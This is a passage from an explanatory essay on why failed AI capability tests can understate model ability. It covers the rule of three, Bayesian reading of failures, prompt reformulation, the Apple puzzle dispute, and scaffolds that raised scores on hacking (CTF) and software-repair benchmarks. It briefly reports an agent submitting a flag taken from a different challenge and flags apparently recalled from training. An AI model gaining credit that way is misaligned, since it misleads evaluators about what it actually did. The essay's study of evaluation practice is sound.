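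Their conclusion makes a positive claim about base models and a negative claim about the training method. Later work mostly supports the positive claim. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the models they were trained from. Under a tight token limit, most of the change came from whether the model finished its answer, and the starting models closed most of that gap when given more tokens. With enough tokens, the trained models were mainly more reliable. Problems that the starting model had answered wrongly in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting the reverse cases. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and 3.5% of those results held up.

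Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had a base model write its own solutions but use the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This happened at about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement on AIME. In their main comparison, forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. The substituted tokens came from a trained model, so the results don't show that the base model would have found them alone. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found the familiar trade-off in a model with 14 billion weights, whose success rate rose by 2.1 points with one attempt but fell from 66.7% to 63.3% with 64.

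The claim that a model cannot do something has held up less well. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen solutions in training. A small Qwen model solved none of the puzzles in one family in 128 attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain that the usual algorithm compares each attempt with the average of its group, so if every attempt scores zero there is no difference to learn from. Sun and colleagues got round this by first rewarding programs that passed some of the tests, then rewarding only complete solutions. In that second stage, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly and eventually reached 100%.

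Cai and colleagues had a stronger model write out solutions to a few hard problems before each round of reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. However, the stronger model may have supplied what the base models lacked, and Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model's solutions can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Sun and colleagues' puzzles are the clearer counterexample because no other model provided the answers.

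Even so, the training that most developers used may work much as Yue and colleagues described. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion but limits it to "current" practice. The puzzle result is compatible with that limited conclusion, though it contradicts the claim that reinforcement learning can never add an ability.

### When every attempt fails

The 128 failures in a row on the puzzles limit how high the model's success rate could plausibly be. A model with success rate p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. At any higher rate, the model would have had more than a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. So after n failures and no successes, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on the success rate, which statisticians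 call the rule of three.

After 300 failures, the upper bound on the success rate is 1%. After 128, it is 2.3%, so the attempts alone don't show that the Qwen model had no chance at a given puzzle. During training, Sun and colleagues drew 16 attempts per puzzle at each step. At a success rate of 2.3%, about 31% of those groups would have contained a success, giving ordinary training plenty to learn from. But ordinary training stalled, so the real rate was probably much lower.

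The bound is also easy to mistake for a prediction about future attempts. Brown and colleagues tested eight Pythia models on competitive programming, and none solved any of the problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. For each model and problem, the bound on the success rate is 0.03%. But if the rate were 0.03%, another 10,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. The rule of three alone is not enough to forecast such rare successes.

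If a fault affects every attempt, the bound doesn't measure the model's ability. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved every grade-school problem in Brown and colleagues' sample except one, which it failed 10,000 times. The answer key for that problem was wrong. The 0.03% bound that the rule of three gives here applies to the model's chance of producing the key's incorrect answer.

Most importantly, the rule covers only the conditions the testers sampled. If a model fails 300 times to add two long numbers when told to reply with the sum only, its success rate with that prompt is probably below 1%. This doesn't show how it would do with a calculator and a different prompt. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) goes too far when it suggests that a problem lies beyond a model's "intrinsic reasoning boundary" if the model still fails after a vast number of samples. The samples could all share a prompt that doesn't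 suit the model.

Untried prompts and tools are not further random draws from the same distribution. Testers try the ones they happen to think of, while users look for ones that work and tell each other when they find them. Drawing prompts at random from a long list would not solve the problem, because users need only one prompt that works. If one prompt in 1,000 works, a tester who draws 300 at random will find none that work about 74% of the time.

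### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

A failed test is evidence that a model lacks an ability. If the model had the ability, the test would have had some chance of revealing it, so a failure makes it less likely that the model has it. We can calculate the strength of this evidence with Bayes' rule.

Suppose a tester initially thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack some ability. A model with the ability passes the test 90% of the time, and a model without it always fails. Out of 200 such models, 100 have the ability, and 10 of those fail. The 100 without it also fail, so 10 of the 110 models that fail, or about 9%, have the ability.

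If 100 of 200 models have an ability and the test would reveal it only 30% of the time, 70 of those 100 fail, along with the 100 models that lack the ability. The chance that a failing model has the ability is then 70 out of 170, or about 41%. That chance was 50% before the test, so the failure is hardly worth reporting as evidence that the model can't do the task.

The conclusion also depends on how likely the ability seemed before the test. If other evidence, such as success on closely related tasks, had already made the ability 90% likely, failing the better test would still leave it at about 47%. A critic and a developer can therefore see the same failed test and reasonably disagree about what the model can do. They should at least be able to agree on how likely the test was to reveal the ability if the model had it, and a report of a failure is hard to use without some estimate of that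 probability.

More attempts improve a test, but only up to a point. Suppose that if a model has an ability, there is a 30% chance that the tester's prompt can elicit it. Running the prompt 300 times makes the tester more likely to see a success if the prompt is suitable, but doesn't help if it is unsuitable. If the tester initially puts the probability of the ability at 50%, no number of failures with that prompt can bring it below 41%. A second prompt with its own independent 30% chance could bring it down to 33%, but would add almost nothing if it repeated the first one's mistake.

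## Failures reversed by a better prompt or answer format

Testing a second prompt adds little if it has the same flaw as the first, so it helps to know what flaws prompts can have. In most of the cases below, testers reworded the prompt or asked for a different form of answer, without changing the model's weights. Many of the models, such as GPT-3 from 2020, are obsolete.

### How a prompt can hide an ability

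GPT-3 was built to continue text, so it has to infer the task from the prompt. A question with no context could come from a quiz, a novel or a joke. If a joke is the most likely continuation, the model writes one, whether or not it could answer correctly.

The tokenizer can also hide the digits of a number, as it hides the letters of "strawberry". It may split 1234567 into chunks of uneven length, so that the digits of two numbers no longer line up for addition. Adding commas, as in 1,234,567, forces a split at every third digit from the right, and this greatly improved GPT-3's arithmetic. Putting spaces between the letters of a word helps in the same way.

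Labeling each digit with its place can also help. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to multiply 7869 by increasingly long numbers. When the prompt told Flash to first write each number as a polynomial, so that 7869 became 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9, it did better than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the ordinary prompt.

A model can also fail because the prompt demands an immediate answer. It does a limited amount of computation for each token, and a long sum may need more. If the model writes down its intermediate results, it can use them in later steps.

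Finally, a grader may reject a correct answer because of its form. Suppose a puzzle takes 32,767 moves and the model writes a short program that prints them all. A grader that accepts only a list of moves will give the program zero.

### Questions that GPT-3 misread

In 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about. OpenAI had not given them access to the model, so their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay, who had access, ran their questions about everyday situations. In one published example, a thirsty person with a cold has poured a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by saying that the person drank it and died.

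The juice passage reads like the start of a murder mystery, so a death is a reasonable guess about how the story continues, even though it is an implausible effect of drinking the juice. This suggests why GPT-3 failed, but finding out whether it could do better requires changing the prompt, as people did when testing GPT-3 on nonsense questions.

Kevin Lacker gave GPT-3 an informal Turing test and found that it answered nonsense questions as if they were sensible. For example, it answered that the sun has one eye. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI then added an introduction describing a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* tested a longer version of this prompt, with which GPT-3 correctly labelled 14 of 15 nonsense questions and 29 of 36 sensible ones.

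One of those 29 needed a change to the prompt. GPT-3 had rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", apparently because every example in the prompt that began with "How" was nonsense. Adding two sensible "How" questions fixed this. GPT-3 also rejected a question outside the 29, about why Hawaii has so many rainbows. One of the nonsense examples had mentioned both Hawaii and rainbows.

Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, and tried a similar prompt that also allowed the answer "I don't know". GPT-3 labeled a meaningful question about Dutch landscape paintings near a hot dog stand as nonsense, and answered that it didn't know whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Based on a very small sample, Davis judged it better than chance but "certainly not reliable". GPT-3 could therefore tell sense from nonsense to some extent, which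 refutes the broad claim that it couldn't, but nobody had found a prompt that made it reliable on unusual questions.

OpenAI's own researchers also underestimated GPT-3. Their 2020 paper reported that it scored about 49% on Word in Context, a test of judging whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Random guessing would score 50%. They suggested that the model was weak at comparing sentences, but better prompts later raised its score above 70%.

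OpenAI reported that GPT-3 translated much better after seeing solved examples. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, doubted that a few examples could teach a model French, and thought the examples mainly showed it which task to do. They measured translations from French into English with BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations. On the larger of two models, OpenAI's prompt format scored 18.7 without examples and 27.9 with ten. A prompt with no examples, which only put "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it, scored 33.3.

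Adding one example to that simple prompt lowered the score to 27.6, because GPT-3 sometimes treated the example as part of a continuing story. On the smaller model, the simple prompt did not beat the prompt with ten examples, scoring 23.5 against 25.1. OpenAI had reported 38.3 for the larger model with 64 examples, so enough examples did help.

### Room for intermediate steps

BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks for testing the limits of language models. In 2022 Mirac Suzgun and colleagues picked 23 on which earlier models had not beaten the average human rater. The usual prompts showed a few example questions with their answers. Suzgun and colleagues added worked reasoning to the examples, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. With this method, Google's PaLM beat the average rater on 10 of the 23 tasks and OpenAI's Codex on 17.

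The Web of Lies task gives a chain of statements such as "Ann says Bob lies" and asks whether the last person tells the truth. With the usual prompt, PaLM scored about 50% at every size, no better than guessing, so it would have been reasonable to expect a larger model to fail too. When the prompt included worked reasoning, scores rose from about 45% for the smallest model to nearly 100% for the largest. The smallest model gained nothing from the new prompt, so the prompt alone did not solve the task.

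A prompt can also supply the procedure for solving a problem. In *GPT is becoming a Turing machine*, Jojic, Wang and Jojic (2023) raised the score of GPT-3 models from 32% to 76% on BIG-Bench puzzles that ask for the order of five objects, given clues about pairs of them. Their prompt was a long worked example that guesses an order, checks each clue, and swaps objects until every clue holds. The model had to apply this procedure to new puzzles, but the researchers had devised it. The result therefore refutes the claim that GPT-3 couldn't carry out a search of this kind, but is little evidence of whether it could have invented one. They also point out that when one model beats another on a test, the second may just not have been given its best prompt.

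### Nested grammar

Comparisons with people raise the same difficulty. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested whether language models could match verbs to subjects in nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", where "holds" belongs to "man" and "are" belongs to "keys". The models did almost perfectly on short nested clauses, but their accuracy fell below chance when the clauses had three extra words, like "near the cabinets". People did better, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked a human-like grasp of nesting.

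Andrew Lampinen of DeepMind noticed that the people had received instructions and practice but the models had not. He gave a larger model, Chinchilla, a short prompt with less content than the human training. It then did better than the people had, and handled deeper nesting than they had been tested on. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first. These results show that the comparison between people and models was unfair, but not that the original models could have done the task, because Chinchilla was a different model.

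### The puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known recent dispute of this kind concerns reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple) tested several of these models on four puzzles that can be made harder one step at a time.

In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides on a line. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is present. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

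| Puzzle | Shortest solution | Where models began to collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, n disks | 2ⁿ − 1 moves | 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping, n of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing, n pairs | 11 moves for three pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World, n blocks | Depends on the arrangement | 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

The team took 25 samples at each puzzle size and let most of the models write up to 64,000 tokens. Every reasoning model's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. The team also compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without long reasoning. The versions without it did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning versions did better on medium ones, and both failed on hard ones. Near the size where their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models started to write less working,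 although they had plenty of tokens left.

Shojaee and colleagues gave the models prompts that spelled out the solution method for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Even when the models only had to follow the steps, their accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as it had without the method. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

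### Output limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, found a serious mistake in the River Crossing tests run by Shojaee and colleagues. The puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, but the grader counted every one as a failure of the model. Shojaee and colleagues later removed these puzzles, but replied that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, where a solution exists.

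Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of output tokens, or predicted that they would. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes 40,950 tokens and a 13-disk solution takes 81,910, so a 64,000-token limit rules out 13 disks. The limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where a solution takes only 2,550 tokens. In the revised reply, Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models stopped before reaching the limit. One model's output included a statement that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

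Some models may have cut their answers short, but that doesn't explain the wrong moves. A model that only stops early leaves a list of moves that is correct but incomplete. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

Lawsen then changed the answer format, asking for a function in the programming language Lua that would print the 32,767 moves for 15 disks, instead of asking for the moves themselves. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen says there were too few trials for firm statistics. This overturns any claim that the models could not produce a solution for 15 disks. It doesn't show that they could carry out the moves themselves, and they may have written the program from memory, since the standard version is widely available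 online. Shojaee and colleagues gave this as a reason for excluding tools.

The Blocks World prompt required the shortest solution, which is extremely hard to find in general, but the grader accepted any valid solution. A model that followed the prompt was therefore attempting a harder task than the one the researchers were scoring.

### What the replications found

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When given only solvable river crossings, the model solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That is easier than it sounds, because two pairs can repeatedly cross and send one pair back with the boat. The model had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, where the models Apple tested had mostly failed, but it struggled with four and five pairs and a boat for three.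 The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

The failure on Tower of Hanoi was harder to reverse. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues kept each answer short by asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time and giving it the current position before each request. Its success rate still dropped sharply at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rules. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) let a model make one move per tool call and see the result, but this did not delay the collapse.

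A more elaborate scaffold did succeed. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, with small models that do no long reasoning. Each call to the model saw only what it needed for one move, and the scaffold kept asking until one answer led every other by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes agree with each other, the right move wins with probability

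p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

At p = 0.99, a lead of three votes leaves about one error per million moves, so the whole run would be error-free only about 34% of the time. A lead of four raises that to about 99%.

Voting helps only where the right answer is the most common one. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that this holds for Tower of Hanoi but not for Checker Jumping, where models got most moves right but got a few wrong more than half the time. On those few moves, more votes only confirm the error. Different models got different moves wrong, which suggests that the moves were not impossible in themselves. When the scaffold asked for the next eight moves wherever the votes disagreed, and combined the overlapping answers, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 checkers of each colour, whereas it failed beyond 11 when asked for one move at a time.

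### Which part of the claim survived?

It remains true that the 2025 models, working alone in a single answer, failed at Tower of Hanoi at sizes that fitted easily within their output limits, but the explanation is in more doubt. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separate planning, which is deciding what to do, from execution, which is doing it. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and told them which numbers to add to a running total. The task needed no planning, but errors still built up, and models without long reasoning made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. GPT-5 managed over 2,100 steps in one go, against 432 for Claude Sonnet 4.

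If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a model has a 50% chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps without an error. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A small improvement in accuracy per step can therefore greatly increase the number of steps a model completes before its performance collapses, which is hard to reconcile with a fundamental barrier.

A constant error rate does not fit Apple's results exactly, though. If the models had made an error on one move in 40 throughout, they would have solved five disks, which take 31 moves, less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved them nearly always. Raju and Netrapalli propose that small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, add up over a long text until one produces a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has a noise rate r and a second parameter for the number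 of ways an error can go. When the second parameter is 2, the formula becomes

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²)),

where c is the length of the task. With an invented noise rate of 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 moves, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. On a graph this would look like a collapse, although the same process operates at every length.

The formula fitted well when Raju and Netrapalli tested it on Tower of Hanoi with ten disks and a prompt that gave an explicit rule for every move. Two adjustable parameters can fit many falling curves, so the result is only moderate evidence for their mechanism. They take the failure to follow a given rule as a sign that reasoning was not the problem, while Shojaee and colleagues took the same kind of failure as a sign that it was. The disagreement is partly about whether carrying out steps accurately counts as reasoning. If it does, the 2025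 models had a real weakness in reasoning. Either way, the experiments don't show that the models were unable to understand the puzzle or find a method.

Later models go further before they fail. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results on nine kinds of puzzle, each with graded levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro reached level five or six on most of them, closely followed by Gemini 3 Pro, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically collapsed between levels one and three on the more demanding puzzles.

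Newer models still fail on some long tasks without tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested the models Sol and Opus on circuits of increasing depth. At a depth of 127, each got 3 answers out of 100 right, and at 255 Sol got one and Opus none. When the models could run code, accuracy at high depth was at least 88%. The claim that models cannot do long exact computations without tools therefore remains true of some recent models at great enough depth, but the broader claim that they cannot do such computations at all is false when they can run code.

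### Knowledge that models do not express

Models sometimes fail at a task despite having knowledge that a small hint brings out. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models definitions and asked for the matching words. They counted a failure only if the word never appeared in 21 attempts, which happened for 15–29% of English words and 57–72% of a harder Chinese set. The models could still pick out most of the missed words from four options.

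Multiple choice is weak evidence that a model knows a word, because the model can work out which option fits. Xia and colleagues therefore gave the first letter, or the first character in Chinese, and asked again. This raised the rate at which the word appeared by 50 percentage points in English and 30 in Chinese, compared with another 20 attempts without a hint. A wrong letter lowered the rate. Given a definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times without a hint, but when told that the word began with "u", it answered correctly in all 20 samples.

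A first letter also rules out most words, and Xia and colleagues say their controls can't distinguish remembering the word from searching among the few that fit. Either way, the model had to know the word to produce it, and hints almost never led models to produce invented words. The models date from 2024, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current ones.

Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, collected 300 stories and pieces of advice from GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. None solved a problem by miracle or unexplained coincidence. When Shigemura asked for such solutions directly, the models supplied them in 80–87% of trials. One person labelled all the outputs and did not count doubtful cases as miracles, so the true number may be slightly above zero. If the count is correct, zero in 300 gives an upper bound of about 1% on how often the models write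 such solutions unprompted, but it is almost no evidence about whether they can.

### Is needing a special prompt a limitation?

Critics can accept all these reversals and still argue that a system is limited if it needs a particular prompt or answer format to succeed. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor would start to doubt that the student understands arithmetic. By the same reasoning, if a model succeeds with one wording but fails with an equivalent one, its success may depend on something narrower than the ability people credit it with.

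People are sensitive to wording too. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that it was Noah. Nobody concludes that they don't know the story. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore think that a system can have an ability and still make predictable errors in one setting, and that critics have to show that lacking the ability explains the whole pattern better.

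The critics' reply does support the claim that the model is unreliable when people phrase the task in their own way, and Davis's questions are good evidence of this for GPT-3. But the reply doesn't support the claim that no prompt would work, which a single good prompt refutes.

How much credit to give the model also depends on what the person writing the prompt had to know. Anyone can put commas in a number or ask the model to show its working without knowing the answer, so the model gets the credit for success with those prompts. Jojic and colleagues had to know how to solve the puzzles to write their puzzle-solving procedure, though they didn't need to know the answer to each one. The first letter of a missing word usually has to come from someone who knows the word. Giving the letter can show that the model has the word stored, but it doesn't help a person who is trying to find the word.

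## Low scores on hacking and software tests reversed by tools and longer runs

A better prompt can't give a model information it can get only by acting. Programmers who can't run their code miss faults that a single run would expose, and nobody can break into a network without seeing how it responds. For tasks like these, testers usually put the model in a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools and see the results. Many low scores on hacking and programming tests rose sharply when testers improved the scaffold or let the model run for longer. In several of these cases, testers also switched to a newer model, which makes it harder to tell what caused the rise.

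### What a scaffold adds

If a model writes a command, nothing happens until the scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the model's input.

With a command line, the model can look up facts it would otherwise have to guess, such as which files a folder contains, and use programs for exact calculations. Error messages show it when a step has failed, so it can try something else. A written plan makes it less likely to spend the whole run on its first idea. Retries reduce the effect of bad luck, and a check, such as a set of software tests, shows which attempt to keep.

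Correcting errors matters most in long tasks. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If a single mistake ruins the run, the model completes about 36% of runs. Now suppose the scaffold reports every mistake and the model repairs four out of five. Each step then ends up correct 99% of the time, and the model completes about 82% of runs, although it still gets each step right on the first try only 95% of the time.

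A scaffold can also cause failures by discarding information. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Its official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Without changing the model's weights, OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old messages with a summary, a technique called compaction. *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix, says the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens. One of the games has six levels, and no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any beyond the first. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3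 benchmark* (2026) shows that Sol solved all six with the new scaffold.

### InterCode-CTF: from 29% to 95%

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the player exploits a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 such challenges at high-school level. Its creators reported in 2023 that GPT-4 solved 40 of them. In March 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of the 81 they used, or about 30%, and suggested that the model had little ability to exploit such weaknesses. That September, Talor Abramovich and colleagues solved 72 of the 100 with EnIGMA, a scaffold that let models operate interactive programs. They credited the result largely to the models' use of these programs.

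Three months later, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) reported in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* that they had solved 81 of 85 challenges, or 95%, without interactive programs. The team worked at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities. Most of their changes were ordinary. The original scaffold showed the model only its last five commands and cut each result to 500 characters. The new one kept the full history and allowed longer results. Models had often found the flag but run out of turns before submitting it, so the team eventually raised the limit from 10 turns to 30. They also installed more software and used a setting that made the model write commands in a valid format. They had the model write down its reasoning before every action, a method called ReAct, and make a plan partway through. The model had five attempts at each challenge.

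The rise from 29% to 95% therefore combines several changes, including a different model and a different set of tasks. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 challenges, most of which needed websites that were no longer available. If all 15 count as failures, their score falls to 81 out of 100, still above EnIGMA's 72.

Their results for GPT-4o at different stages make it possible to separate most of these effects.

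| Setup | Solved (of 85) | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic scaffold, one attempt | 26 | |
| GPT-4o, basic scaffold, ten attempts | 43 | +17 |
| GPT-4o, full scaffold, five attempts | 79 | +36 |
| Same, but the newer o1-preview writes the plan | 81 | +2 |

More attempts account for 17 of the 55 additional tasks solved, the scaffold for 36, and the newer model for 2. The scaffold's share may be understated, because the third row allowed half as many attempts as the second. The first three rows show a reversal with the same weights, as GPT-4o went from 31% to 93%. Nobody in this comparison ran Gemini 1.0 in the new scaffold, so it is unknown how far DeepMind's figure understated that model's ability.

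With the basic scaffold and one attempt, GPT-4 solved 40 tasks and the newer GPT-4o only 26. A tester comparing those scores might have wrongly concluded that hacking ability had declined.

Turtayev and colleagues also removed parts of their best setup one at a time. Without the valid-format setting, it solved eight fewer tasks, and with 10 turns it solved four fewer. Removing the plan, removing the extra software, and cutting the time limit per command from five minutes to ten seconds each reduced the total by three. These losses add up to only 21. One reason is that the team never removed the written reasoning, which they considered their most important improvement. Another may be that one part can make up for the loss of another, since a model that lacks one tool has five attempts to find another way. The weights still mattered, since replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini reduced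 the total by ten, more than any of these changes to the scaffold.

GPT-4o may also have seen some of the answers in training. In one run the agent used a web address from a different challenge and submitted that challenge's flag. When the team told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, although seven of those tasks looked easy enough to solve in a turn or two. Subtracting all nine from GPT-4o's total in the full scaffold would still leave 70 of 85, but other memorised answers might have gone undetected. Memorisation affects the comparison between scaffolds less than it affects the final score, because the model's weights were the same throughout. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) makes the more general point that a correct flag isn't enough to tell how the agent found it. Showing that a model can hack, and not only that it can produce flags,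 requires reading the record of what it did.

### Project Naptime and the hacking competitions

CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests that Meta published in April 2024, found that language models were poor at exploiting weaknesses in software. Within months Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, built a scaffold called Naptime, which let models read code, run scripts and observe a program as it ran. Turtayev and colleagues report that Naptime raised the best score from 5% to 100% on tests of buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data, and from 24% to 76% on tests of more advanced memory faults. Naptime also allowed several attempts, so the tools don't account for all of the improvement. Since the project aimed to change the setup around existing models, most of the improvement seems to have come without changes to the models'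 weights.

In these cases, one research team reran another's test and got better results. In 2025 Palisade tried inviting outside teams to compete at getting the best performance from AI systems. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* describes two contests. In the first, AI teams and about 150 human teams had 48 hours to solve 20 challenges, and four of the AI teams solved 19. In the second, which attracted nearly 18,000 human players, the best AI team solved 20 of 62 challenges and finished ahead of about 90% of human teams. The AI systems solved about half of the challenges that took the best human teams 78 minutes.

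One team had spent about 500 hours building its system, while another spent 17 hours improving the prompts for existing agents. The contests used new challenges, so their results could not overturn earlier failures on the same tasks. The contests do show how much the effort behind a test can vary. A report that testers could not get a model to do something means little unless readers know how long the testers spent trying. The best AI team missed 42 challenges in the second contest, but this doesn't clearly show inability, because many of those challenges required connecting to outside machines and most of the agents were designed to work on a single computer.

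### Repairing real software

The best-known software test has had the longest run of reversals. *SWE-bench* (2023), by Carlos Jimenez and colleagues, collected 2,294 problems reported in open-source Python projects. The model had to change the code so that the project's tests passed. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96%. A search program picked out files that looked relevant, and the model had to write the whole change in one attempt without running anything, which few programmers would do well.

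In 2024 a team that included Jimenez built SWE-agent, a scaffold with simple commands for searching, editing and running code. GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.5% of the problems with it, compared with 1.3% with the original setup. This reversed the earlier result without changing the model's weights, though the model still failed most of the problems. Later that year OpenAI pointed out that GPT-4's scores on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold.

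Newer models then drove most of the progress, including the rise to over 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of problems that people had checked were solvable. By 2026 the subset was largely no longer useful for comparing the best models. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it that February, citing faulty tests and signs that the solutions had been in models' training data. Testers have moved to harder collections such as SWE-Bench Pro.

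On SWE-Bench Pro, letting models resubmit their work raised scores much more than extending an already generous token budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI up to 30 million tokens per attempt and let them revise and resubmit within the same run. Resubmitting raised the share of problems solved by an average of 14.4 percentage points over the first submission. Going from 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 points.

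Resubmitting raised scores by 16.0 points when the scaffold reported whether each submission was correct and by 12.7 points when it didn't, so most of the gain didn't depend on feedback that requires already knowing the answer. Models that reached a correct repair also tended to keep it, so their last submission was as good as their best. A user could therefore benefit from the gain by taking the last submission, but could not benefit in the same way from Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct answers to maths problems, which were mixed in with thousands of wrong ones.

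### A mathematics Olympiad with a checking loop

Shortly after the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, MathArena, an academic project that tests models on new competitions, had human judges mark several models' proofs. The contest has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants must write full proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 13 points out of 42 (31%), which was not enough for a bronze medal.

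Yichen Huang and Lin Yang then solved five of the six problems with the same model, enough for a gold medal. In their scaffold, Gemini wrote a proof and tried to improve it. It then checked the proof, listed the gaps, and repaired them. The scaffold accepted a proof only after it passed this check several times in a row. At first, the prompts for two of the problems also suggested a method, such as induction, but Huang and Yang later solved the same five without those hints.

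MathArena had already let the model write 32 answers to each problem and choose the best, so more attempts alone don't explain this reversal. Separate attempts can't build on each other, so if all 32 proofs contain a gap, the chosen one does too. A loop that finds the gap can fix it and keep the rest of the proof. The critic in the loop was the same model, so nobody supplied the answers. Because the weights were unchanged, the result refutes the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not produce gold-medal proofs, though MathArena's figure is still a fair measure of what the model did without the loop. Neither setup solved the sixth problem.

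### Longer runs on hacking tasks

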